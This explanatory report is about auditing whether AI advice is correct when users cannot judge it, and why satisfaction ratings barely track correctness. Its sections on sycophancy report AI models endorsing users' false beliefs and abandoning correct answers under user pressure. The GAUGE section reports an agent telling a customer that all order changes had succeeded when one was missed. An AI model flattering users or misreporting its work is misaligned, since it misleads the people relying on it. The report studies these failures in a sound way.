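# Measuring whether deployed AI advice is correct when its users cannot judge it

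## What counts as correct advice, and why can users not tell?

People now ask AI chatbots questions they would once have taken to a doctor, solicitor, accountant or benefits adviser. An audit of that advice tries to estimate how often it is wrong in ordinary use. The British consumer organisation Which? commissioned a survey of 4,189 UK adults in September 2025. In the survey, 51% said they used AI to search the web for information, and nearly half of those users trusted the results to a "great" or "reasonable" extent. The shares who always or often relied on AI were 19% for medical advice, 17% for financial advice and 12% for legal advice.

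That same month Which? put 40 common questions to six AI tools. One question was about how to invest a "£25k annual Isa allowance". An ISA is a British savings or investment account with tax-free returns, and the £25,000 figure was a deliberate mistake, because the most a person could pay in each year was £20,000. Laughlin reports in *Can you trust AI?* that Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected the mistake. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot did not, and gave advice on investing the full £25,000, which could have led a saver to break the tax authority's rules.

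Now put a real saver in the tester's place. Someone who believes the allowance is £25,000 reads an answer about investing £25,000 and finds nothing odd in it. The one fact that would expose the error is the fact they got wrong when they typed the question. (The correct limit was probably not beyond ChatGPT. On another occasion a Which? writer asked it where to put a lump sum of £25,000, without mentioning any allowance, and the answer put £20,000 in a cash ISA and the rest elsewhere, as Which?'s *Can AI really find you the best savings deal?* recounts.)

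Chatbots often fail to correct false premises across a range of subjects. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, turned some 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into questions that assumed the claim was true with varying degrees of certainty. As of December 2025, models that reason step by step before answering failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims. When the question demanded a piece of writing with evidence for the claim, they failed to challenge 37% to 70%. An answer is therefore less likely to correct a mistake when the user is more certain of it.

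### Advice as a credence good

Economists classify things like this as credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them. Darby and Karni added this category in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). Phillip Nelson's 1970 classification already included search goods, such as clothes, which a buyer can judge by looking before paying, and experience goods, such as wine, which a buyer can judge by using them. Car repair is the usual example of a credence good. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) explains that the customer can see afterwards only whether the problem is still there. If the car runs, the customer cannot tell whether it needed a new engine or a small adjustment.

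*AI as a Credence Good* (2026) points out that users of AI advice can usually see its price, speed and interface quality, while its reliability and the later consequences of errors often stay hidden even after use. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) likewise treats a language model consulted for expert knowledge as an expert that consumers cannot adequately evaluate.

Not every answer is a credence good. In 2026, Which? tested AI tools on personal finance questions. ChatGPT directed someone tracing a lost pension to the Pensions Advisory Service, which no longer exists. A user would discover this on trying to contact it. Copilot and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) quoted capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024. A user who sells an asset and sets money aside at the old rate may not learn of the mistake until the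 tax bill comes, or may never learn of it if nobody checks the return. Both errors are factual, but users reliably discover only the first. As a rough rule, users can check advice when acting on it quickly and visibly shows whether it was right, such as when they call a phone number, submit a form or try to fix a printer.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that a customer who can make the diagnosis, such as a patient with medical training, may face no credence problem. But people tend to ask because they lack the training. Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Credible, Not Always Correct*, read 153 accounts on Reddit by people who had used AI on their own legal problems. Only 17.3% described checking the output independently, by asking a second model, looking up an authoritative source or consulting a professional. Separately, in 19.6% of the threads the user had put the advice to other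 Reddit users while there was still time to act on their comments. Some people surely checked without mentioning it, and Reddit posters are not a representative sample. But the explanation Owens and colleagues offer doesn't depend on the exact figure. They say that users lack the legal expertise needed to judge whether the advice is correct, which is why they asked the chatbot, so they go by whether it reads like a lawyer's work, whether it is specific and whether it reassures them.

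In *Advised by an Algorithm*, Biermann, Horton and Walter (2025) tested whether people can learn from experience which advice to trust. They asked 1,565 online participants to estimate the number of dots in a picture with the help of an algorithm built to guess too low. Explaining how the algorithm worked made people follow it less but didn't improve their estimates. Showing them the true number after each round did. Counting dots is very different from applying tax law, but the result is relevant here because people who ask about a tax rate or a mole on their arm usually get an explanation without being shown the correct answer afterwards.

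### The four parts of correctness

An advice error is a statement, omission or recommendation that a competent professional, given the same facts, would call wrong.

Factual accuracy is the most obvious part of correct advice. In the 2025 Which? test, Meta AI got both the time limits and the amounts wrong for flight-delay compensation, and anyone with a copy of the rules could check that answer.

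Completeness is harder to assess, because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there. When asked about slow broadband, Meta AI and Google's AI Overviews told users they could leave their contract without penalty, but left out that this holds only for providers that have signed a voluntary code. Omissions may be the larger part of the problem. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on cases that doctors had sent to specialists for advice, with panels of specialists rating each possible action. More than 80% of the potentially severe errors were actions the systems failed to recommend. Those questions came from doctors, so the figure may not apply to questions from the public, but a layperson is even less likely than a doctor to notice that a test is missing.

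Advice also has to fit the person. In the 2026 Which? test, ChatGPT and Gemini gave 60 to 180 days as the period travel insurers look back over for existing medical conditions. British insurers generally want at least the past two to five years. The testers had not said where they were, so it is unclear which facts count as "the same facts" in the definition above. A competent professional would often ask for a vital fact that the user left out, and failing to ask can itself be the error.

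Audit results depend heavily on which facts about the user are counted. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had an AI judge (a language model that grades another system's answers) score the safety of health and finance advice, first without a profile of the user and then with one. For highly vulnerable users, the scores for identical answers fell from 5 out of 7, "safe", to 3, "somewhat unsafe". In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) found a similar effect in real use. They collected 15,555 health conversations donated by ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Where there was enough history, they had an AI judge score each conversation again using what the user had revealed in earlier ones. About a quarter of the conversations first rated low-risk were then rated high-risk. An auditor therefore has to decide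 beforehand whether "the facts" means the last message, the whole conversation or everything the service has stored about the user.

The last part is the right degree of certainty or urgency. An answer can name the correct illness and still send the patient to the wrong place, or to the right place too late. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, a 2026 study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 clinician-written cases under 16 sets of conditions, for a total of 960 responses. In true emergencies, the tool recommended too little urgency 52% of the time, including for diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. It did recognise the textbook emergencies, stroke and anaphylaxis, as the medical reference service epocrates noted in *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation*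 (2026). That is of limited help to users, who may be most likely to recognise those emergencies unaided.

### Errors and harms

An advice error is a fault in the advice itself, whatever the outcome. In the 2025 test, Gemini suggested withholding money from a builder who does a bad job. Which?'s experts advise against this because it can deadlock the dispute and put the customer in breach of contract. Some builders would presumably return and finish the work anyway, and their customers would remember the advice as good.

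Good advice can also end badly. In *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, Emons (1997) gives the example of a wisdom tooth that hurts although it was in perfect condition at the last check-up. The pain doesn't prove that the dentist missed anything. Users who judge advice by its results will mistake some good advice for bad and some bad advice for good, and so will auditors who only count bad outcomes.

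A critical error is one that *could* cause serious harm or loss if the user acted on it, whether or not anyone did. Roughly one in five of the conversations that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella studied got a high-risk rating, but only 4.4% to 6.0%, depending on the country, got the lowest score on the scale. They interpreted all these scores as measures of risk because they did not know what happened to the users. Wu and colleagues also measured potential harm, and found that individual AI systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, while doing nothing could have led to severe harm in 37%. So even a high rate of critical errors does not show whether people would be better off without the service.

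### The arithmetic of an audit

An audit of correctness estimates what share of all the answers a service gave to real users in some period contained an advice error, and what share contained a critical one. The audit needs to state its unit, because the same data can give different figures when counted by answer, conversation or user. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella gave each conversation the score of its worst answer and found that about one conversation in five was high-risk. In the same data, between 52% and 62% of the users in each country had received at least one high-risk response.

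Suppose a service gives 1,000 answers and 50 of them are wrong. A person or program then checks all 1,000 and flags any that seem wrong.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Right answers | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The check's sensitivity is the share of wrong answers it flags, 40 out of 50, or 80%. Its specificity is the share of right answers it leaves unflagged, 855 out of 950, or 90%. Even with these rates, only 40 of the 135 flagged answers, or about 30%, are wrong. Counting every flagged answer as wrong would also give an error rate of 13.5%, when the true rate is 5%.

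The culprit is the base rate, the share of answers that are wrong to begin with. Right answers outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1 here, so a small slip rate among the right ones produces more flags than a high catch rate among the wrong ones. With a base rate *p*, the share of flags that are real errors is

sensitivity × *p* / [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)].

With the same check, the share rises to 67% if 200 of the 1,000 answers are wrong. It falls to about 7% if only 10 are wrong, which is closer to what one would hope for with critical errors.

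The same effect occurs with false premises. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) stresses that most real questions have true premises. Many test sets, however, contain a high proportion of false ones. Systems that verify every premise do well on those test sets but are less accurate on a realistic mix, because they reject true premises that they failed to prove. A chatbot that disputed every figure would have caught the £25,000 allowance, but most of its other objections would have been wrong.

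Nobody can read every answer a large service gives, so auditors read some and generalize to the rest. That works if they draw a random sample, in which every answer has the same chance of being picked. Answers that users complained about and conversations from volunteers are not random samples. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited paid participants through a crowdsourcing platform and accordingly warn against reading their rates as national figures. Google objected to the 2026 Which? test because 15 queries is not a representative sample size. The larger problem is that Which? chose the questions, and even 15,000 questions chosen the same way would still not show what share of real users got a wrong answer.

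Even a random sample will miss the true share by a little, and a confidence interval expresses how much. Say the 1,000 answers above are a random sample from a service's millions, and that experts have correctly found the 50 wrong ones. The estimate is 5%, and the usual 95% interval is

5% ± 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000),

or about 3.6% to 6.4%. If auditors repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true share. Whether the service gave two million answers or two hundred million makes almost no difference to the width. The rarity of the error makes a great deal. If 5 of the 1,000 answers contain a critical error, the estimate is 0.5% and the interval runs from roughly 0.2% to 1.2%, so the true figure could be less than half the estimate or more than double it. Wu and colleagues make a related complaint about reviewing samples by hand,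 which can miss the rare, severe failures that matter most.

Sathyanathan and colleagues report that one model handled false claims correctly 67.2% of the time, with an interval of 66.7% to 67.6%. That interval accounts only for sampling error, not for mistakes by the AI judge that marked the answers. The judge scored 0.93 against human annotators, on a scale where 1 is perfect. This is good, but the judge's errors could still shift the result by more than the roughly half a point either way that the interval allows.

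Auditors have four main ways to find the errors themselves. They can ask an expert panel of qualified professionals to rate a sample of answers against a written standard. They can test the live system with seeded test cases, which are questions, like the ISA one, whose right answers they settled in advance. They can use outcome tracking to find out what happened to people after they received the advice. They can also use disagreement sampling, in which experts review the answers on which models, classifiers or other reviewers differ.

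## How closely do user ratings follow correctness?

Most services already ask users for a thumbs-up, a satisfaction score or whether they would come back. These are forms of user approval, meaning any favourable signal from users, and they cost almost nothing to collect. If people gave wrong answers clearly lower ratings than right ones, auditors could estimate the error rate from the ratings and save much expert time. Testing this requires conversations that people have rated and that someone else has marked right or wrong without relying on the ratings. Few studies have both, and the most detailed one covers online shopping and flights.

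### Satisfied customers, failed tasks

Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, used a test in which an AI agent handles customer-service requests for a shop or an airline, with another language model playing the customer. Each task has a definite right result, which a program checks mainly by looking at the final state of the company's database. The researchers, who work at Amazon, had three people read 150 of the transcripts and score them from 1 to 7, without telling them which tasks had succeeded. In the table below, an average score of 5 or more counts as satisfied.

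| | Task failed | Task succeeded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 23 | 17 | 40 |
| Not satisfied | 63 | 47 | 110 |
| Total | 86 | 64 | 150 |

Of the 150 conversations, 40 satisfied the raters. Of those 40, 57.5% had failed, compared with 57.3% of the rest. The ratings were therefore no help in predicting whether customers got what they came for.

If every rating below 5 in the same table is treated as flagging an error by the agent, the ratings have a sensitivity of 73% (63 out of 86) and a specificity of 27% (17 out of 64). Flagging 73% of the transcripts at random would give the same result on average.

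With only 40 satisfied conversations, the usual 95% interval around 57.5% is wide, from about 42% to 73%. The correlation between satisfaction and success is firmer evidence because it uses all 150 transcripts. It was −0.147, which makes a true correlation much above zero unlikely. The raters agreed closely with one another (0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), so they were not scoring at random. They also rated respect, clarity, helpfulness and whether they would return, and between 56% and 64% of the conversations with high scores on each measure had failed.

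In one conversation, the customer asked the agent to change all his pending T-shirt orders to a purple v-neck in size small. The agent reported that both changes had gone through, and the customer left content. The agent had missed a pending order, but the raters gave it 5.5 out of 7.

Some features of the study make the result less surprising. Nobody in it was a real customer. The raters read a model's conversations, and their instructions were to rate the feeling of being served, not the mechanics, though satisfaction surveys measure something quite similar. The tasks were also orders and bookings, not professional advice. A real customer would discover the mistake when the wrong T-shirt arrived, but GAUGE measured approval at the end of the conversation, before anyone could have found out.

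The raters saw only what the customer saw. Bodhwani and colleagues also had a language model grade a larger pool of some 3,700 conversations, in which 40.2% of the tasks had failed. When the model was given the customer's goal and the agent's actions behind the scenes, such as looking up and editing orders, 20.0% of the conversations it accepted had failed. When it was given only the spoken turns and told to react like an ordinary shopper, the figure was 32.7%, and across their full range its scores separated successes from failures no better than chance. The 20.0% isn't directly comparable with the human raters' 57.5%, because the two pools differed. In the paper's side-by-side comparison with the human panel, the model with the additional information accepted 63 conversations, 30 of which had failed.

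In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran an earlier version of the same test with 451 people playing the customers. Each person dealt with the agent directly and then filled in a survey. The automatic success score was again largely unrelated to how good people thought the service was.

Zhou and colleagues, though, blame the score rather than the people. The program requires an exact match with one expected final state, so it can fail an agent that solved the problem in another legitimate way. It also doesn't distinguish completing a task from correctly refusing a request that company policy forbids. Later audits also found faults in some of the tasks. This is a fair objection to treating either study as a pure comparison of opinion with truth, since some of the "failures" may have been acceptable service.

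Zhou and colleagues' results also suggest that GAUGE may have made the raters' job harder than it would be with real conversations. They found that when the agent makes a mistake, simulated customers tend to change course quietly, while real people push back. That pushback could alert a rater to the failure, and transcripts with simulated customers would often lack it.

### Advice for people facing abuse

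Advice about technology-facilitated abuse is much closer to what a solicitor or caseworker provides. Such abuse includes installing spyware on a partner's phone or taking over their email account. For *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) gathered questions from victims' posts on Reddit and Quora and from published research. They put these questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and two chatbots built for victims of partner abuse, Ruth and Aimee. Two expert reviewers checked the answers against sources such as victim-support organisations. They found that 86% of 268 answers fell short on accuracy, completeness or safety.

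Separately, 114 people who had experienced such abuse read five answers each and rated how confident they would feel following the advice and how difficult it would be to follow. These ratings are arguably more relevant than satisfaction because they bear on whether someone acts on the advice. They did not differ significantly between the answers that experts had called perfect and the rest.

That null result is weak evidence by itself. Only 22 of the answers were perfect, and the analysis split them among four chatbots, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. Three or four people rated each answer and agreed poorly, so the average rating was too noisy to follow the experts' verdicts closely, even if users had some sense of which answers were good.

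Users had the highest average confidence in Aimee, 2.35 on a scale from 0 to 3, and also found its advice the easiest to follow. But experts judged 74% of its answers unsafe, the highest share of the four chatbots. GPT-4o had the lowest share, 54%, although the experts reviewed it on more questions than the others. Many of the unsafe answers lacked a warning, for instance that locking an abuser out of an account could provoke him or prompt him to destroy evidence. Users who don't know about a risk have no reason to rate an answer lower for omitting the warning.

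Ruth, however, had both the lowest confidence score and the highest share of answers with inaccuracies, 62%. A charity that chose among these chatbots by user confidence would therefore have avoided the least accurate one but picked the least safe one. Four chatbots are too few to support a broader conclusion. The participants' comments suggest that they marked Ruth down for long answers at least as much as for inaccurate ones, since 41 of the 71 complaints about overwhelming answers were about Ruth.

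### When the error rate changes

The studies so far compare ratings across answers or chatbots. Another approach is to vary the error rate on a live service and see whether satisfaction changes. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a trial at the company T-Tech, where a new AI agent answered questions about a referral programme, such as when a bonus arrives or who qualifies. For eight days, T-Tech randomly assigned customers to the new agent or its older scripted bot, and each handled about 17,500 conversations.

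Professional assessors reviewed 747 interactions, which T-Tech had sampled at random, without knowing which system had produced them. An error counted only if at least three of five assessors put it in the same category. The share of interactions with at least one consultation error fell from 25.9% with the old bot to 9.3% with the new agent. But mean satisfaction also fell, from 4.45 to 4.38, and the share of negative ratings rose from 18.8% to 20.4%, though neither of these changes in ratings was statistically significant.

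If each interaction with an error had lowered satisfaction by one point, cutting the share of such interactions by 16.5 percentage points should have raised mean satisfaction by about 0.17 points, but it fell by 0.075.

Ratings may have failed to rise for other reasons. Customers rated only 10.1% of conversations with the old bot and 8.8% with the new agent. The old bot also passed 36.7% of conversations to human operators, compared with 19.2% for the new agent, so some of the satisfaction customers reported with the old bot may have been with the operators.

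More importantly, most of the improvement came from a drop in actions unrelated to the customer's needs, from 17.1% of interactions to 1.5%. Irrelevant advice, which is closer to wrong advice, rose from 4.4% to 6.6%, though the difference may be due to chance. Customers might reasonably overlook an irrelevant action but still care about a wrong answer. The trial is therefore good evidence that satisfaction can stay the same while expert-found errors fall by nearly two thirds, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if wrong advice fell by as much.

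T-Tech kept reviewing conversations after launch. In the first 25 days, assessors found errors in 1,644 of 13,615 consultations, about one in eight. Most of these errors were probably minor, since a separate review of 722 segments from the trial put critical errors at 0.7%. Average satisfaction stayed between 4.08 and 4.10 over four full weeks of monitoring. Because the error count is a single total, these figures can't show whether satisfaction changes with the error rate, which may also have been steady. Errors were somewhat more common than in the trial and satisfaction somewhat lower, though Stoianov and colleagues warn that the customers and the review samples may have differed. A manager could not tell from a steady score of 4.1 whether errors occurred in one consultation in eight or one in twenty.

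GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant for questions about matters such as tax, benefits and visas, offers a similar comparison without the randomisation. Its developers judge answers on criteria that include factual accuracy, completeness and adherence to published guidance, according to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). They combine subject experts' review with automated grading, and monitor live use for possible quality and safety problems. The standard is strict enough that an answer covering only part of a question often counts as inaccurate.

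GOV.UK Chat's measured accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90%, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). User satisfaction in the recent pilot, within the GOV.UK app, was 64%, about the same as in the early pilot. It was just under 65% then, when answers were not accurate enough for the site, according to the Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024).

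Accuracy rose by 14 points and measured satisfaction didn't change. But the later satisfaction figure comes from only 45 survey responses, and its 95% interval is about 50% to 78%. The early figure comes from 157 responses and has an interval of about seven points either way. Satisfaction could have risen by as much as 15 points without showing up in these surveys. It is also unclear whether the 76% describes the same answers that the early users rated.

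The GOV.UK comparison is suggestive at most, because the service and its users had also changed. Answers had slowed to an average of 10.7 seconds, and about 12% of questions within the assistant's scope still got no answer, which would annoy people without counting against accuracy. Different users can also shift a score when the service stays the same. In GAUGE, the agent succeeded as often with simulated customers who were anxious as with those who were sceptical hagglers, yet a model rating the conversations as a shopper scored the two groups 1.2 points apart out of 7.

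In a smaller, cleaner test from the same project, the team showed 144 people answers at four different speeds, and satisfaction rose when the answers came faster. Speed is useful, but it doesn't make an answer about childcare payments more likely to be right.

### Patients and their doctors

Medical researchers have compared ratings with records for much longer. In *Patients' global ratings of their health care*, Chang and colleagues (2006) studied 236 people aged 65 or over in two American managed-care plans, all at risk of declining health. The researchers scored 13 months of each person's care on 207 measures covering 22 conditions, mostly using medical records. The patients then rated their care overall and said how well their doctors communicated.

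The average rating was about 9 out of 10, but the same patients had received the recommended care only 55% of the time, according to the announcement from RAND (2006), which led the research. Patients who reported better communication gave higher overall ratings. After the researchers adjusted for other patient characteristics, the technical quality of care was not significantly associated with the ratings.

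The measures in this study score doctors on whether they did what they should have done, so they capture omissions, which made up most of the potentially severe errors that Wu and colleagues found in AI systems. This makes the study a useful parallel, but it has limits. The patients were old and frail, the study covered few plans, and nearly everyone gave high scores, which left little variation to correlate with anything. The ratings also covered a year or so of care, including visits and personal ties, while a thumbs-up covers one answer.

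Later studies in other countries found similar results. *Comparison of Perceived and Technical Healthcare Quality in Primary Health Facilities*, a study from Ghana, found a slight negative correlation, about −0.10, between clients' views of a facility and its technical quality. *Evaluating Primary Health Care Performance from User Perspective in China*, a review of Chinese surveys, notes that patients' opinions of their doctors' technical skill correlate only weakly with measures taken from medical records. The gap is evidently not limited to chatbots, and an AI service that asks its users for star ratings is using a method that has worked poorly for human professionals.

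### When ratings do carry information

People's opinions still have some value as evidence. The Ghanaian study also asked the staff, and their view of quality correlated with technical quality at 0.46. Some of that correlation may come from knowing what inspectors look for, but clients lack the staff's knowledge of what good care involves. A tax accountant who asks a chatbot tax questions should have the same advantage in rating its answers, so a service that knows which of its users are professionals could reasonably give their ratings more weight.

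People who know a subject also appear to be selective when they judge AI answers. Björkegren, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?*, took questions that teachers in Sierra Leone had sent to an education chatbot and asked 25 other teachers to judge replies from the chatbot and from a web search, without telling them which was which. The judges marked 10% of the chatbot's replies as containing inaccurate information, against 31% of the web results. The study had no answer key, so we don't know whether the replies they marked were the inaccurate ones.

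Ratings also follow correctness more closely when the fault is easy to see. To test their method, Bodhwani and colleagues deliberately impaired some versions of the agent. Three had length limits so tight that their messages broke off partway, and the human raters gave them averages of 2.7 to 3.1 out of 7. The working versions scored between 3.2 and 4.7. A fourth impaired version could take only six steps before the conversation stopped. It never completed a task, but each message read well, and it scored 4.6, almost as high as the best working version. A sudden drop in satisfaction can therefore be a good warning that a service has visibly broken, but satisfaction won't drop when a service is fluent and wrong.

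Seeing the result helps too. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who saw the right answers as they went along adjusted their reliance on an assistant to its accuracy. This fits the dot-counting experiment by Biermann and colleagues.

In a more lifelike case from health care, *Patient-reported experience and quality of care for people with schizophrenia* compared patients' answers with an audit of the care that different health trusts provided. Patients' satisfaction had no significant correlation with a trust's overall audit score (0.209), but their rating of their own outcome did (0.329). The difference between the two coefficients is small enough that it could be chance. Satisfaction did correlate with the audit's score for care planning, and patients can tell whether they have been given a care plan. It had almost no relation to the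 quality of drug treatment, which is much harder for patients to judge, whereas the outcome rating was related to it. Asking people how they are now may give an auditor information that satisfaction ratings miss.

Users' comments can also be more informative than their scores. In the abuse study, participants mentioned the fear of provoking the abuser 72 times in their comments. The experts separately noted 80 cases where an answer failed to warn about escalation. The confidence scores did not reflect this overlap.

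*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) makes the most direct case for written feedback. The researchers took 1,000 real exchanges in which a user had objected to an answer or asked for clarification, and had AI models revise the answer with and without seeing what the user wrote. Seeing the feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. The researchers had first removed a little over half of the feedback because it reflected personal preference, such as when a user asked for a pasta recipe and later said it should be vegan.

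These percentages come from an AI judge that decided whether the revision had dealt with the complaint. On real conversations, its verdicts agreed only weakly with a human check (0.24, against 0.81 on artificial examples with planted errors). A more basic problem is that "fixed" means the model did what the user wanted, even if the user was wrong. If the saver from the Which? test had objected to a correct answer and insisted that the ISA allowance was £25,000, a revision that adopted that figure would count as a success.

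A written objection is far more useful to an auditor than a thumbs-down because it usually names the supposed fault, which an expert can then check quickly. Some objections will be right, and others will come from the user's own mistake. Users only object when they notice something, so the number of objections can't be used to estimate how many errors went unnoticed.

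## Why do satisfaction and engagement part from correctness?

### Users seldom see the right answer

People can learn from experience whom to trust only if they find out who was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, by Jones, Wong and colleagues, tested how much this matters in four experiments. Participants answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a chatbot, instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, some chatbots always argued for the right answer and others never did. The fifth conversation measured how far participants still followed them.

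The table gives the share of people the chatbot persuaded in that fifth conversation. "Feedback" means people saw the right answer after each conversation.

| Fifth question | Earlier advice | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the person was unsure about | Always right | 95% | 90% |
| | Always wrong | 61% | 89% |
| One the person was sure about, and had right | Always right | 67% | 38% |
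| | Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

The top half compares two separate experiments. The bottom half comes from a third, which assigned students to feedback or no feedback at random. With feedback, people followed the chatbot with the good record far more than the one with the bad record. Without it, the always-wrong chatbot did at least as well. (The gap between 48% and 38% could easily be chance.)

In the third experiment, the chatbot always argued for the wrong answer in the fifth conversation, to people who were on average 95% sure of the right one. The 67% is therefore the share of people who had learned to trust a reliable chatbot and gave up a correct answer when it misled them.

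People without feedback often noticed the errors. During the first four conversations of the third experiment, the chatbot persuaded 81% of the people who disagreed with it when its answer was true, but only 48% when its answer was false. Yet people who had heard only false arguments were no harder to persuade at the end. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable.

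That caution is more reasonable than it sounds, because 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Someone who disagreed with the chatbot therefore had little reason to be sure which of them was mistaken. Participants also couldn't judge a chatbot by how often it agreed with them in the first four conversations, because the study had every chatbot agree in two and disagree in two, whatever its record.

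In the fourth experiment, which gave everyone feedback, some people had another participant as their adviser instead of a chatbot. In the first disagreement, before the adviser had a track record, the chatbot persuaded 83% of people and the human adviser persuaded 50%. Trust in the chatbots started high and fell only when people saw evidence of failure. Users of a tax or benefits service may never see such evidence.

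These were five short conversations about puzzles, most of the participants were students, and nobody earned anything for being right. The chatbots were also told to argue for falsehoods, whereas a real service errs by accident and may hedge when unsure. A person with money at stake might be more suspicious, but they still wouldn't have the correct answers to check the advice against.

### What users judge instead

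People who don't know the right answer judge advice by what they can see, such as whether it sounds confident and resembles what a professional has told them before. Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026), in *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, tested this by showing pairs of chatbot transcripts to 100 adults who worked on a large campus in Bangalore. The transcripts were about a cold, a toddler's diarrhoea and a tension headache. Both chatbots in a pair made the same correct diagnosis, but one recommended what clinical guidelines advise, such as rest, fluids and paracetamol for the cold. The other recommended what Indian patients often get and guidelines advise against: antibiotics, an antidiarrhoeal drug for a child under two, or an injection.

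About 54% of people preferred the wrong advice in at least two of the three cases. That is not statistically different from an even split, so their approval was almost no guide to which advice was medically correct. The overall figure also masks opposite preferences by education. Of the people whose schooling had ended by grade 12, 72% preferred the wrong advice, compared with 36% of those with a degree.

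Many participants did not count advice to rest as treatment. One asked why anybody would take time off work to see a doctor and come home without a tablet. Others found the correct chatbot less believable because it offered options, which their own doctors never do. Users like these may rate correct advice poorly, because correctness as defined earlier includes the right degree of certainty, which sometimes means telling people to wait or that the answer depends.

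Participants also called the chatbot that prescribed the wrong treatment smarter, more human and more empathetic, although the conversations were otherwise equivalent. They seem to have liked the prescription and then credited the chatbot with the qualities of a good doctor. If so, asking users to score warmth and competence separately from overall satisfaction won't isolate the part of their ratings that concerns correctness.

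A second group of 100 people compared the chatbot that gave wrong advice with a version of the correct one that added a short reason, for instance that antibiotics treat bacterial infections and not colds. In this group, 85% preferred the correct advice, up from 46%, though the recommended treatment was the same. A reason is arguably part of good advice, so some of that rise was deserved, but reasons can also make wrong answers more persuasive. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, 17% of people abandoned the right answer after a bare message naming the wrong one, compared with 42% after talking to a chatbot that could argue for it.

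### Agreement with the user

People also tend to approve of answers that take their side. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with or flatters users to please them.

The largest body of evidence from real use comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) had Claude classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgements or take over the user's decisions. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. Usually Claude had endorsed something the user already believed, such as a theory that colleagues or the government were watching them. Claude made things up much less often.

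The researchers also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was below average when users had apparently acted against their own values or judgement, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it, but it remained above average when they had apparently adopted false beliefs.

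The contrast between those last two results is partly an artifact of the method. The classifier recognised regretted actions largely by expressions of regret, and adopted beliefs by remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", so the two groups would be expected to give different ratings. The higher approval for conversations with mere potential doesn't have this problem, but nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. These conversations also aren't all advice errors, since a user who lets Claude choose between two job offers, for example, may have been told nothing false.

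Experiments can vary the agreement deliberately. For *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that either affirmed what they had done or did not. People rated the affirming chatbot's answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They also came away surer that they had been in the right and less willing to make amends. Another 804 people read written cases in which Reddit users had agreed that the person asking was in the wrong, and they too rated the affirming answer 9% higher. (A third experiment, in the version that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026, brought the total to 2,405 people.)

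Quarrels rarely have a known correct answer. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, came closer to measuring factual correctness. They gave one model several sets of instructions, ranging from putting accuracy first to agreeing with the user even against the facts. All the versions scored about the same on ordinary exam questions. But when a simulated user kept pressing for a different answer to factual questions, the accuracy-first version finished with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the model without special instructions and 8.7% for the most sycophantic version.

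Separately, 200 people each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one version of the model. Satisfaction was lowest with the accuracy-first version, which averaged 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the default model, which had no special instructions. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the default model and the most sycophantic version, although the default model had kept to the truth under pressure about seven times as often.

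A developer who chose among these versions by user satisfaction after such conversations would have rejected the one that best resisted pressure. But the comparison doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers, because the policy questions had no right answer and the participants never saw the factual failures. The instructions also changed the model's tone, not just its readiness to agree, so people may have disliked the accuracy-first version for being blunt.

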